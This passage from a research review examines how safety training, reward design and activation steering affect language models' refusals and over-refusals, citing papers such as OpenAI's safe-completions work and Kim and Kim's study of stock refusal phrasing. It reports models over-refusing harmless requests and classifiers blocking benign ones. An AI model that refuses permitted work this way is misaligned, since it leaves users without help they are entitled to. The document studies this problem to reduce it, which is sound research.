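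Fable 5's advantage over Opus 5 disappears on claude.ai, where any difference between them is within the margins of error. The two models with the highest harmless response rates there also over-refuse the most. Some models offer a better trade-off between harmlessness and over-refusal than others, but a safety prompt still increases both in each model.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

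*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed the rewards in its safety training for GPT-5. Earlier training had taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse. This works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked in neutral terms how to ignite a firework material from a distance, but flatly refused a blunter request for the same information. GPT-5 withheld the details when given the neutral request, but pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the supplier.

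The training first shows the model examples of direct answers, restricted high-level answers, and refusals that offer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies them to get the reward:

r = h · s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. Suppose responses to a dangerous request are scored for helpfulness (h) and safety (s). A complete answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe general answer with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so the model learns to give the general answer.

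The product does not strictly limit harm, however. A more detailed answer that breaks the policy slightly, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8, would score 0.72, higher than the safe one. How often this happens depends on how heavily the safety score penalises minor violations.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two smaller experimental models. The smaller models differed only in their safety training, so comparing them gives the best evidence here that the training objective affects the trade-off. The one trained on safe-completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones, and its safe replies were more helpful on all three. GPT-5 Thinking was more helpful than o3, and safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious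 ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The gain in helpfulness was largest on malicious prompts, at more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale, a reply with safety information scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores at least 3. Much of the gain therefore comes from more useful refusals, which refusal and over-refusal rates would not measure. Bai and colleagues had wanted this kind of reply from their "hostage negotiator".

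Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. When comparing the two experimental models, they judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied.

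The one loss was on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, where the experimental safe-completion model was slightly less safe than its counterpart. Yuan and colleagues expect these extra failures to be less severe, since unsafe replies were generally milder after safe-completion training. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were of moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

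### Training on reasons instead of stock refusals

Ordinary safety training can produce the same trade-off as steering. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B resisted more than 90% of toxic prompts after training on toxic prompts paired with refusals, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace much of this over-refusal to the wording of the training replies, which typically open with a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", and then give a reason. They trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. For two of the models, the table shows the share of harmful requests they answered from the MaliciousInstruct test set, and then their over-refusal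 rate on XSTest, which here includes partial refusals and overcautious answers.

| Replies to harmful requests in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 2% / 61% | 0% / 51% |
| Stock refusal only | 2% / 52% | 1% / 44% |
| Reason only | 6% / 29% | 6% / 25% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 5% / 20% | 8% / 17% |

Training on reasons alone roughly halved over-refusal. The models still rejected most harmful requests by explaining that the act was illegal or dangerous. Safety declined slightly on MaliciousInstruct, where both models answered a few more of the requests. But on four tests with disguised or adversarial requests, each model's average rate of harmful compliance was one point lower than with stock refusals. Average accuracy on six capability tests changed by less than a point.

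Repeating the same opening seems to affect over-refusal more than what the opening says. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama's over-refusal rate was 56%, nearly as high as with a stock refusal. With 15 different refusal statements, it was 45%. They suggest that a model easily associates a repeated opening with surface cues, such as the word "kill", and so learns less about what makes a request harmful.

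To test this, they added the stock refusal to a training reply only when the request contained a chosen word. The model then complied less often with harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", compliance fell from 88% to 72%, but stayed at 88–90% when they had chosen a different word. The evidence for "money" is weaker. Compliance fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. Each figure is based on only 50 requests.

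Kim and Kim also combined their training with SCANS, Cao and colleagues' method for steering a model towards or away from refusal depending on a detector's output. In the Llama model trained on stock refusals with reasons, SCANS reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 61% to 48%. Removing the stock refusals from the training data reduced it to 29% without steering. Adding SCANS then reduced it only to 26%, because there was less over-refusal left to correct. In this small model, improving the training data reduced over-refusal more than steering did.

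### What training does to a steering vector

Researchers can also steer a model during training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* while training on Dolci, an open dataset of paired replies. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

Some of the preferred replies in Dolci comply with unsafe requests. Training on the data made models refuse fewer harmful requests, and also fewer harmless ones. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent the drop in refusals of harmful requests in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping, which adds a term to the training objective that depends on how strongly a reply expresses refusal, fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Raising the term's weight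 increased refusals of harmful requests further, so the weight can be used to adjust refusal during training, as steering strength can afterwards.

Bhalla and colleagues then added a refusal vector to the trained models at increasing strengths, and the refusal rate followed an S-shaped curve. Wolf and colleagues' theory predicts this shape, but, as in their own tests, averaging over requests that switch to refusal at different strengths could also produce it.

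Bhalla and colleagues tried to make a model learn more refusal by steering it with a vector while it trained on the preferred replies. But some of those replies taught it to comply with harmful requests, which worked against the steering. The vector had less effect on models trained this way, and the researchers suggest that this is how training reduced the conflict.

In the earlier threshold model, training would do this by reducing w·r, the amount each unit of steering strength adds to the sum that decides refusal. A vector recomputed from the trained model also had a weaker effect than normal, but the reduction was smaller. The refusal direction therefore probably moved during training and also lost some of its influence.

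Steering on the rejected replies worked better. Some of these replies are refusals of harmful requests, which ordinary training would make less likely. If the added vector already accounts for the refusal, training should weaken refusal in the weights less. The vector also kept more of its effect after training, which fits this explanation, though Bhalla and colleagues did not test the mechanism directly. A steering strength that developers choose before further training may therefore be wrong after it.

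### Steering in research and in products

None of these documents from Anthropic and OpenAI describes adding a vector or clamping a feature to set the balance between refusal and over-refusal in a public product. OpenAI's paper describes training. For Opus 5, Anthropic describes training, the system prompt, real-time probes, classifiers and monitoring. The addendum for Opus 4.1 mentions measures "to steer and detect for malicious use" but doesn't explain the phrase, so it isn't evidence of activation steering. Companies don't disclose every safeguard, so these documents don't rule out activation steering in deployed models.

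The safeguards outside the model have their own trade-off. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's classifiers a wider safety margin because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, and accepts that they will block some harmless requests. They block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Anthropic measured Opus 5's over-refusal rates without its additional production safeguards, so the product may block more harmless requests than those rates suggest.

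The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do something similar, but this method acts on the model's activations while it runs.
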